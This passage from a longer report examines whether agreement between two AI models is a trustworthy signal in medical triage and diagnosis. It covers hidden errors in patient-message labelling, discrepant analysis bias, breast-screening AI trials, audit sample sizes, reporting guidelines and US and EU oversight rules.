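The labels that GPT-4o-mini and Llama agreed on were right 56% of the time, compared with 51% for Llama on all 300 messages. Llama alone would also have been right on 56% of those 172 messages, because the gate doesn't change any label it accepts. They were easier for Llama than the other 128, on which it was right 43% of the time. The higher figure therefore doesn't mean that consulting the second model made the labels more accurate.

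Zhou and Li warn against comparing accuracy on agreed messages with accuracy on all messages. Each model was prompted to state its confidence as high, medium or low, so it would be fairer to compare the agreed messages with an equal number of messages on which Llama was most confident.

The same problem affects comparisons between pairs. Llama and Qwen3 with four examples had the highest accuracy on agreed messages, 59.9%, compared with 56.4% for GPT-4o-mini and Llama. But the second pair was more accurate when it agreed on "self-care" (94% against 92%), "urgent review" (26% against 24%) and "emergency" (56% against 45%), and less accurate only for a routine visit. The first pair has the higher average mainly because "self-care", the easiest label, makes up 38% of its agreed messages, compared with 31% for the second pair. The differences for each label are small enough to be chance, but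 a clinic that chose a pair by its average could pick the one that is less accurate when it agrees on "emergency".

### Eight missed emergencies

An average can also hide the errors that matter most. The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini and Llama by label.

| Agreed label | Messages | Right | Agreed error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-care | 53 | 50 | 6% |
| Routine visit | 35 | 20 | 43% |
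| Urgent review | 66 | 17 | 74% |
| Emergency | 18 | 10 | 44% |
| All | 172 | 97 | 44% |

The 49 wrong "urgent review" labels vary in their consequences. The error wastes a clinician's time if the patient needed only a routine visit, but a wait of 24–48 hours could be fatal if the patient needed an ambulance.

Zhou and Li do not say how many emergencies passed the gate with a lower label, but the number follows from their scores. The F1 score for a label is

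F1 = 2 × found / (2 × found + false alarms + missed)

For emergencies, the best-case F1 score is 0.692. There are 26 emergencies, and the gate accepted eight false alarms (the 18 agreed "emergency" labels minus the ten correct ones). To get that score, the workflow must find 18 emergencies and miss eight, since 36 / (36 + 8 + 8) = 0.692. Neither model labelled any emergency as less serious than "urgent review", so all eight missed emergencies must have received that label. The other 41 wrong "urgent review" labels were for patients with less serious problems.

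Almost a third of the emergencies would therefore get the wrong label without anyone reading the message. The best-case result includes these errors, because even a perfect reviewer can't correct a label the gate has already accepted.

The clinical AI evaluation paper that describes the urology audit also shows how good overall agreement can hide dangerous errors. Language models rated the safety of answers from a decision support system for children's medicine, and on a graded scale their ratings agreed with those of physicians. When the prompt asked only for a pass or fail, the models passed 89–100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

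Zhou and Li recommend that a person read every message labelled "urgent review" or "emergency", whether or not the models agree. They suggest that clinics could test accepting "self-care" labels automatically, with audits. With this pair of models, such a gate would accept 53 of 300 messages, reducing coverage from 57% to 18%. Three of the 53 labels were wrong, and with so few messages the true error rate could plausibly be from 2% to 15%.

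The rates would also differ in an ordinary inbox. Zhou and Li used keywords such as "chest pain" to collect a higher share of serious messages than a random sample would contain. How far an agreed label can be trusted depends on how common each condition is.

### Explanations of correct predictions only

Some researchers ask experts to judge explanations only for cases that the model got right. In *Explaining graph convolutional network predictions for clinicians*, Tekkesinoglu and Pudas (2024) built a model that uses test scores, brain scans and other data to classify people as having normal cognition, mild cognitive impairment or Alzheimer's disease. They chose five correctly classified cases and showed them to 11 experts in Sweden. The experts first made their own diagnosis, then saw the model's prediction with a chart and written reasons.

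Experts accepted both the prediction and the reasons in 71% of the 55 responses, accepted the prediction but not the reasons in 14%, and thought the prediction was wrong in 15%. One participant objected that age does little to distinguish mild impairment from Alzheimer's disease. Another did not understand why being male should count as evidence of mild impairment.

The study is a useful first check on whether the reasons make sense to experts. But because every prediction was correct, experts who checked the reasons carefully would get much the same results as experts who accepted every prediction. The study therefore can't show whether a plausible explanation would have led them to accept a wrong diagnosis. The experts' own diagnoses were wrong 12 times, and the only predictions they rejected were the model's correct ones in eight of those cases.

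An explanation gate also shows reasons for wrong labels. In the diabetes test by Mannocci and colleagues, 27 of the 126 matching labels were wrong. A fair study of the explanations would draw its cases at random from all 126. A sample of only five would have about a 30% chance of including no wrong labels, so a study of how doctors respond to misleading reasons would need many more cases.

### Checking only the disagreements

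The remaining distortion arises when people look up the correct label only for cases on which two models disagree. This seems efficient because at least one model is wrong in every such case. It also happens automatically with a decision gate, since reviewers see only the cases on which the models disagree.

Suppose a hospital checked only the 28 mismatches in the diabetes test and assumed that the other 126 labels were right. It would find 11 errors and conclude that the forest was wrong on 7% of the 154 patients. The forest was actually wrong on 38 patients, or 25%. The check would miss the other 27 errors because the language model gave the same wrong label.

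Medical laboratories have long made this mistake, which they call discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution. A researcher compares a new test with an older, imperfect one. If the two agree, the researcher assumes both are right. If they disagree, the researcher uses a third test, the resolver, to decide which is right.

In *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis* (1996), Hadgu criticised the use of discrepant analysis to evaluate DNA tests for chlamydia. He warned that the method makes a new test look more accurate than it is, even if the resolver is perfect. Miller also criticised the method in *Bias in discrepant analysis* (1998).

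The 2007 guidance from the FDA, which regulates diagnostic tests in the United States, includes an invented example of 220 patients, 51 of whom have the condition.

| | Old test positive | Old test negative |
|---|---|---|
| New test positive | 40 (39 have the condition) | 5 (all have it) |
| New test negative | 4 (1 has it) | 171 (6 have it) |

The tests agree on 211 of 220 patients, or 95.9%. A researcher who uses discrepant analysis retests only the nine patients whose results differ. The resolver's result matches the new test's for eight of them, so the researcher changes those eight old results. Agreement rises to 219 of 220, or 99.5%.

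The new test now seems to have missed one of 46 patients with the condition, for a sensitivity (the share of such patients it detects) of 97.8%. It actually missed seven of 51, for a sensitivity of 86.3%. Six of those seven tested negative on both tests, so nobody retested them and the researcher counted them as healthy.

Retesting only the disagreements can never make the new test look worse, because it can turn disagreements into agreements but leaves existing agreements unchanged. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2003), an earlier draft of the same document, points out that even resolving disagreements by coin flip would improve the apparent agreement. With nine disagreements, coin flips would turn an average of 4.5 into agreements, raising agreement from 95.9% to 98.0%.

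*The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016) gives general formulas for the case where the tests err independently. If the resolver is perfect and neither test gives false alarms, they reduce to

Apparent sensitivity = s / (s + (1 − s) × r)

where s is the true sensitivity of the new test and r is that of the old one. The denominator is below 1 unless one of the tests detects every case, so the result is too high. It is also higher when the old test is worse. A new test that detects 80% of cases appears to detect 83% if the old test also detects 80%, and 89% if the old test detects only half.

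Shared errors increase the bias. In the FDA's example, the old test detects 40 of the 51 patients with the condition. If the two tests erred independently, the old test would detect five or six of the seven patients that the new test missed, and the new test's apparent sensitivity would be about 89%. The old test actually detects only one of the seven, which raises the apparent sensitivity to nearly 98%. Medical AI models often share errors too, so checking only their disagreements could be especially misleading.

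Experts on test evaluation have largely rejected discrepant analysis. The systematic review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* reports that it is typically not recommended, and *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* cites it as an example of how a study can introduce bias. Some researchers still use it. In *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel*, researchers retested 62 discrepant results, of which 34 stayed unresolved. The paper then reports that the panel's agreement with positive results from the comparison methods "improved to 95.3%".

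Another evaluation, *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, handles the same situation better. A third test agreed with the new panel in 55 of 86 disagreements and with the older method in the other 31. The researchers published those counts but did not change any results, explaining that the third test is also imperfect and that they had used it only on the disagreements.

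The FDA knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity by resolving only the disagreements. It recommends also checking a random sample of the agreements against the best available standard, and the calculation must then allow for the sampling. If a hospital checked all 28 disagreements in the diabetes test and a random third of the 126 agreements, it would expect to find 11 errors by the forest among the disagreements and about nine among the sampled agreements. Because only a third of the agreements were checked, each of those nine counts three times. The estimated total is therefore 11 + 27 = 38, which is the actual number of errors.

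### The figures a sound test reports

The table gives the main figures for the gate that uses GPT-4o-mini and Llama. Llama, the more accurate of the two, is the classifier.

| Figure | Result |
|---|---|
| Coverage | 172 of 300 (57%) |
| Agreed error rate, self-care | 3 of 53 (6%) |
| Agreed error rate, routine visit | 15 of 35 (43%) |
| Agreed error rate, urgent review | 49 of 66 (74%) |
| Agreed error rate, emergency | 8 of 18 (44%) |
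| Emergencies accepted with a lower label | 8 of 26 (31%) |
| Share of the classifier's errors sent to review | 73 of 148 (49%) |
| Classifier alone, all messages | 152 of 300 right (51%) |

The share of errors caught is perhaps the most informative of these figures. The gate sends 43% of messages to review, and reviewing a random 43% would catch about 43% of Llama's errors. Disagreement catches 49%, only slightly more. A developer should also report how accurate the whole workflow is with real reviewers, and compare that with the classifier alone and with reviewers who read every message.

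Coverage should be calculated over every case, including those with unusable output. Zhou and Li's gate keeps these cases in the count by sending unusable answers to a person. The FDA warns that discarding unclear results is likely to bias the estimates, and that leaving out difficult patients makes a test look better than it is.

The same figures are needed for each important group of patients. An agreed error rate of 5% among 1,000 patients could mean 4% for 900 of them and 14% for the other 100. Coverage can also vary, so one group may get far more automatic decisions than another. Zhou and Li's labelling guidelines set a lower threshold for escalating messages about infants, older people, pregnant women and people with weak immune systems, so those are the obvious groups to report separately. The FDA also recommends separate results for each clinical site, with a confidence interval and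 the raw counts beside every percentage.

Once the gate is in use, the agreed error rate can be estimated only by auditing accepted cases. Reviewers should label a random sample of them without seeing the models' label, which might influence them. To estimate an error rate p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, the sample needs about

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

cases. If the hospital expects a 5% error rate and wants to know it to within 2 percentage points, it needs 456 cases.

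A hospital may instead want to show that the error rate is below some limit. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors in n cases would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 299 cases. An audit of 299 cases with no errors is therefore good evidence that the rate is below 1%. But this test is hard to pass. Even a gate with a true error rate of 0.5% would pass only about 22% of the time. Allowing one error makes the test somewhat easier to pass but raises the required sample to 473 cases.

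Auditors' mistakes limit what an audit can show. If auditors are wrong on 5% of cases, they will record about 15 errors in 299 correct labels. To show that the error rate is below 1%, a hospital would need a more reliable standard, such as several clinicians who settle their disagreements, or a record of what later happened to the patient.

Each label needs its own sample, because an audit of all accepted cases would consist mostly of cases with common labels. The two models agreed on "emergency" for 18 of 300 messages, so collecting 299 such labels would take about 5,000 messages, and probably more in an ordinary inbox. A much smaller sample can reveal serious problems. If auditors had read 20 randomly chosen messages from the 66 with an agreed "urgent review" label, they would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one of the eight missed emergencies.

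## What have clinics and regulators asked of such workflows?

In much of Europe, two people read every mammogram, and a further review settles the cases on which they differ. Several breast screening programmes have tried replacing one reader with AI. This is the closest practice to a decision gate that researchers have tested on real patients, although one reader is still a person. Screening programmes also eventually find out how often two readers agree on a wrong answer, because most women whose cancers both readers missed are diagnosed within a few years.

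### What agreement triggers

In breast screening by Britain's National Health Service (NHS), if both readers choose "normal", the woman gets a negative result and is invited again three years later. If only one reader wants to recall her for more tests, the case goes to a review called arbitration. Centres differ when both readers choose "recall". Of the two London centres in Warren, Venton and colleagues' *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026), one recalls the woman at once and the other arbitrates first.

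If AI takes the second reader's place, an agreed "normal" means only one person has looked at the images, and nobody reviews the result. Accepting an agreed "recall" automatically is safer, because follow-up tests will usually expose a false alarm.

In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran a Google AI system in the background at 12 screening sites. The NHS still required two human readers, and its record software required a reason for every recall, which the AI did not provide.

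### ScreenTrustCAD

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) describes ScreenTrustCAD, an early test of AI during ordinary screening. Two radiologists and an AI system separately read the mammograms of 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital. If all three readings were normal, the woman got a negative result. If any reading was abnormal, two radiologists discussed the case with the AI's score and markings in view. Because every flagged case went to this discussion, the researchers could calculate what each combination of readers would have found.

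| | Two radiologists | One radiologist and AI | Two radiologists and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women sent to discussion | 4,104 | 4,972 | 6,002 |
| Women recalled | 1,629 | 1,556 | 1,716 |
| Cancers found | 250 | 261 | 269 |

The radiologist and AI missed eight of the 269 cancers, and the two radiologists missed 19. Nobody could count the cancers that all three readers missed, because the hospital took biopsies only from women it had recalled. A test that checks only disagreements likewise cannot detect shared errors.

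AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports a later analysis of the trial that broke down the results by who flagged each mammogram.

| Flagged by | Share recalled after discussion | Share of recalled women with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% |
| Both radiologists, not AI | 57.2% | 2.5% |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% |
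| All three | 82.6% | 34.2% |

Multiplying the two columns gives the share of flagged women in whom the hospital found cancer. This share is about 1.0% when only the AI flagged the case and 0.5% when only one radiologist did. Yet the reviewers recalled the radiologist's cases three times as often. They may have distrusted the AI, or the signs it picked up may have been harder for a person to see.

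In the two middle rows, the hospital found cancer in 1.4% of the women flagged by both radiologists but not the AI, and in 9.7% of those flagged by the AI and only one radiologist. Two people with similar training may raise the same false alarms, so their agreement can be weaker evidence than agreement between a person and a machine.

### Cancers that neither reader flagged

Warren and colleagues could count shared misses because they used past mammograms from 45,602 women and knew which women had developed cancer within 39 months. They compared the original pair of human readers with a pair consisting of the first reader and Google's AI. For both pairs, 22 present-day readers, working in twos, arbitrated the cases that needed it. The cancer counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

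| | Two human readers | One human reader and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged by at least one reader | 403 | 473 |
| Cancers flagged by neither | 320 | 250 |
| Cases sent to arbitration | 3,449 | 5,283 |
| Cancers recalled after arbitration | 347 | 356 |
| Share of all women recalled | 4.2% | 3.9% |

The human reader and the AI agreed on "normal" for about 39,800 women, and 250 of those women were later diagnosed with cancer. Both were therefore wrong in about 6 in 1,000 of these cases, compared with nearly 8 in 1,000 when two human readers agreed. A better reader could not have avoided all 250 errors. In 155 cases the cancer was found only at the next screening round, and some tumours may have been invisible or absent at the time of the mammogram.

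Before arbitration, the pair that included AI flagged 70 more cancers than the two human readers, but after arbitration the difference was only nine. Arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women with cancer whom it had correctly flagged. But they were usually right to doubt it, since they also overruled it on 2,307 of the 3,124 healthy women it had flagged in arbitrated cases.

Kelly and colleagues' simulation, which covered 115,973 women and used the same AI as the second reader, found 17.7% more cancers, counted before arbitration. In Warren and colleagues' study, the gain was also about 17% before arbitration but less than 3% afterwards, which shows how much it matters whether real people do the reviewing. A simulated gate with perfect reviewers, like the one Zhou and Li used for patient messages, would have kept the whole gain.

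Experts had marked the cancer's location in 84 of the 93 overruled cases. In 36 of these, the AI had correctly flagged the woman as having cancer but highlighted only other areas. The arbitrators who dismissed those flags rejected a correct label, but they were right that the highlighted areas did not show the cancer.

The effect on workload also depends on how each centre uses agreement. Arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that reviews only disagreements and by 22% at the one that reviews every recall. Even so, Warren and colleagues estimate that AI would cut total reading time by 36% at the first centre and 44% at the second, assuming one arbitration takes as long as five ordinary readings.

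Dutch researchers found that AI could replace the second radiologist without reducing accuracy, according to The Irish Times' *AI just as accurate as radiologists at detecting breast cancer, study finds* (2025).

### Accepting only an agreed "normal"

The GEMINI study in Aberdeen, reported in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026), came closest to a decision gate. Using readings from the routine screening of 10,889 women, the study simulated a rule in which AI replaced the human second reader only if it and the first reader both chose not to recall the woman. At one setting, this rule would have detected all 106 cancers that routine screening found, with 37% less reading work and 12% fewer recalls. At a different setting, letting AI also replace the second reader when both chose recall would have saved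 44% of the work but missed one cancer.

In another part of the study, which directly affected patients, the AI flagged 1,345 women whom routine reading had cleared, and reviewers looked at their mammograms again. They recalled 55 women and found 11 more cancers. Four of the 11 had already been through arbitration, so both human readers had presumably chosen "normal" for the other seven. Most of the extra reviews took no more than 30 seconds.

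That takes little extra work and can find errors that two human readers both made. It cannot find cancers that the AI missed too, and de Vries and colleagues do not yet have the three years of follow-up needed to count those cancers. About 10% of the examinations the AI received fell outside its intended use, so it could not read them. Those women would still need two human readers, which would reduce the savings across a whole programme.

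### The Swedish randomised trial

In MASAI, the strongest trial of AI in breast screening, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, reports that one radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists saw the score, and for scores of 8 or more they also saw markings on suspicious areas. A radiologist looked at every image, and the trial had no rule that used agreement between a radiologist's label and the AI's.

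*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial's final results for 105,934 women. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for ordinary double reading, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The trial's main outcome was cancers that appeared between screening rounds, which occurred in 1.55 women per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without it. That difference could be due to chance, but the results were enough to show that AI-supported screening was not much worse. Lång and colleagues' earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women found that screening with AI required 44% fewer readings.

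These results support using AI to decide how much human attention a case gets, but they are not evidence for relying on a match between two labels. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* similarly advises against averaging the results of MASAI and ScreenTrustCAD, because the trials were designed to answer different questions.

A much larger British study has just begun. It will include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the study will test whether software can replace the second reader at 30 sites.

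### What carries over to an explanation gate

In breast screening, when two readers disagree, more people review the case and see both opinions. An explanation gate instead responds to a disagreement by removing one opinion from the screen, and nobody else looks at the case. Much of the safety of double reading comes from the review, so comparing two labels doesn't by itself give an explanation gate the same benefit.

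The low error rate of an agreed "normal" doesn't carry over either, because cancer is rare among screened women. In Warren and colleagues' study, 1.6% of the women were diagnosed with cancer during follow-up, whereas about 35% of those in Mannocci and colleagues' diabetes test were in the diabetic group.

The human reader in a screening pair can also use information that the AI lacks. Google's system did not analyse earlier mammograms, but the arbitrators could compare them with the new images and often changed their decision after doing so. The two models in the diabetes system share the same data, so neither has this advantage.

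The finding about location does carry over. A screening AI can correctly recommend recall while marking healthy tissue, much as the language model gave the correct label, "diabetes", while using the wrong glucose limit. Researchers found the screening errors only because experts had marked where each cancer was. To find errors like the wrong glucose limit, doctors have to grade the written reasons separately from the label.

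### From silent running to a randomised trial

The breast screening studies went through stages that a developer of an explanation gate could follow.

| Stage | Breast screening example | Equivalent for an explanation gate |
|---|---|---|
| Past cases | Kelly and colleagues, 115,973 women | Count matches and shared errors in old records |
| Past cases with real reviewers | Warren and colleagues, 22 readers | Show doctors a random sample of gated screens, including wrong labels |
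| Silent running | Kelly and colleagues, 9,266 cases | Run both models on new patients and show nobody the output |
| Live use on top of normal care | De Vries and colleagues, 1,345 extra reviews | Show the output only after the doctor has recorded a decision |
| Randomised trial | Gommers and colleagues, 105,934 women | Compare the gate with the label alone and with explanations for everyone |

In silent running, the software processes real patients' data while clinicians work as usual without seeing its output. Kelly and colleagues had set their AI's recall threshold using mammograms from 2016. When they ran it silently on new patients, it flagged 11.3% of women for recall at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the researchers reset the threshold, and the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. If the hospitals had used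 the original threshold for real decisions, the extra flags would have overwhelmed arbitration.

An explanation gate could drift in the same way without anyone noticing. If a hospital changed its glucose test, the two models' labels might match less often, and explanations would then appear for fewer patients. A silent run would reveal the change if the software stored both labels and the hidden text for every patient.

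It would make sense for a trial to randomise doctors instead of patients, because a doctor who has worked out what a missing explanation means will still know it when seeing the next patient. The trial would need about 3,100 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in wrong decisions from 25% to 22%, and more to account for patients sharing a doctor. No realistic trial would detect the gate's true effect if it is a small fraction of a percentage point, as the results from lay people suggested.

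### Guidelines for reporting such tests

Three reporting guidelines match different stages of this work. They tell researchers what to publish, and following them does not make a system safe.

STARD-AI (2025) is a reporting guideline for studies of diagnostic accuracy, such as one that counts matches and errors in old records. For a gate, the most important items concern the reference label, missing or unclear results, and the origin of the data. A paper that left out patients for whom the language model gave no usable label would have to disclose the exclusion.

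DECIDE-AI (2022) is a reporting guideline for the first small studies of AI systems in live care. It covers how often users agree with the system, why they don't follow its advice, and whether they change their minds because of it. Researchers studying an explanation gate should report these results separately for patients with and without an explanation, since a single average would hide the gate's effect.

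CONSORT-AI (2020) requires reports of randomised trials to identify the version of the software, explain how its output contributed to decisions, and describe any analysis of its errors. A gate has at least two models and a rule, and a new version of any of them could change which explanations appear.

### The basis of a recommendation

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support software from US regulation as a medical device. One condition is that a health professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not have to rely primarily on it. Another is that the software does not analyse medical images, which excludes the AI systems used in breast screening. A program that uses eight measurements from a patient's record could meet the condition on images, so the condition on independent review matters more for it.

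In its 2022 guidance on the exemption, revised in January 2026, the FDA recommended giving the professional a plain-language account of how the algorithm works, the data behind it and the results of its validation. It also recommended pointing out relevant gaps, such as missing patient data. For the woman with a glucose reading of 187, one gap was whether she had fasted.

Whether a second model's reasons count as the basis of the classifier's recommendation is open to interpretation. On the plainest reading, they do not, because the language model's paragraph may not reflect how the classifier reached its recommendation. LIME's weights come closer to being that basis.

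A developer could reply that the law is meant to stop doctors from relying blindly on software, and that a good explanation with sources lets a doctor judge the recommendation for herself. That reply has some force when the explanation is sound. But a system that relied on the second model's explanations to meet the condition would fail it for every patient whose explanation the gate withheld.

### Human oversight in the European Union

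The EU's AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems, which include much medical software. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee such a system be able to decide not to use it, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output, as Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) note in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*. Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to guard against automation bias.

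An explanation gate leaves the decision with the doctor, so she can override the label. It is less clear that she can oversee it properly if nobody has told her that a missing explanation means the explanation disagreed with the classifier. A decision gate is harder to reconcile with Article 14, because no person sees an accepted label before it takes effect. Letting staff suspend the gate and reverse its past decisions, with regular audits, might plausibly solve this, but that too is an interpretation.

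The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. The right covers listed uses, including emergency patient triage, but not software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. The person can obtain an account of the AI's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. A second model's paragraph about glucose would not be enough by itself, since it leaves out that another model chose the label.

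Under the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, the duties for high-risk systems were to start in August 2026 for the uses the Act lists and in August 2027 for medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, so developers need to check which timetable applies.

### Who answers for an agreed error

Debate about responsibility has focused on cases where a doctor and an AI system disagree. Pozzi and colleagues use the example of a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. An imaginary AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor prefers to monitor the patient without treatment. Ethicists disagree about whether the doctor should defer to the AI, overrule it, or consult a second doctor.

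Pozzi and colleagues criticise all three approaches, partly because the approaches rest on the assumption that agreement is unproblematic. If the doctor had also chosen the full dose and the patient had bled badly, none of them would have prevented the harm, because each applies only after a disagreement.

The case for a second doctor rests on an argument by Kempt and Nagel, summarised by Pozzi and colleagues, that two doctors can exchange reasons and share responsibility for a decision, but a doctor cannot do either with an AI system on equal terms. If that is right, a doctor who agrees with an AI is as responsible as one who decided alone. In breast screening, the first reader would then be solely responsible for a missed cancer, where two colleagues would once have shared the responsibility.

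This argument suggests that responsibility differs between the two gates, though it does not settle legal liability. Under an explanation gate, the doctor makes the decision and is responsible for it. The hospital and the developer share the blame if they knew that matching labels were often wrong and still presented a match as reassurance. Under a decision gate, no doctor has judged the case, so responsibility falls mainly on whoever chose to accept agreed labels without review. Because that choice means accepting a known error rate, someone at the hospital should have to sign off on it.

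Pozzi and colleagues also argue that disagreement can be useful in itself. In their example, the AI's recommendation might lead the doctor to consider a shorter course of blood thinners, which neither the doctor nor the AI had initially proposed. An explanation gate gives the doctor no such prompt when the second model disagrees with the classifier. If the second model was right and the patient came to harm, the hospital would have to explain why its software had withheld the correct answer from her doctor.
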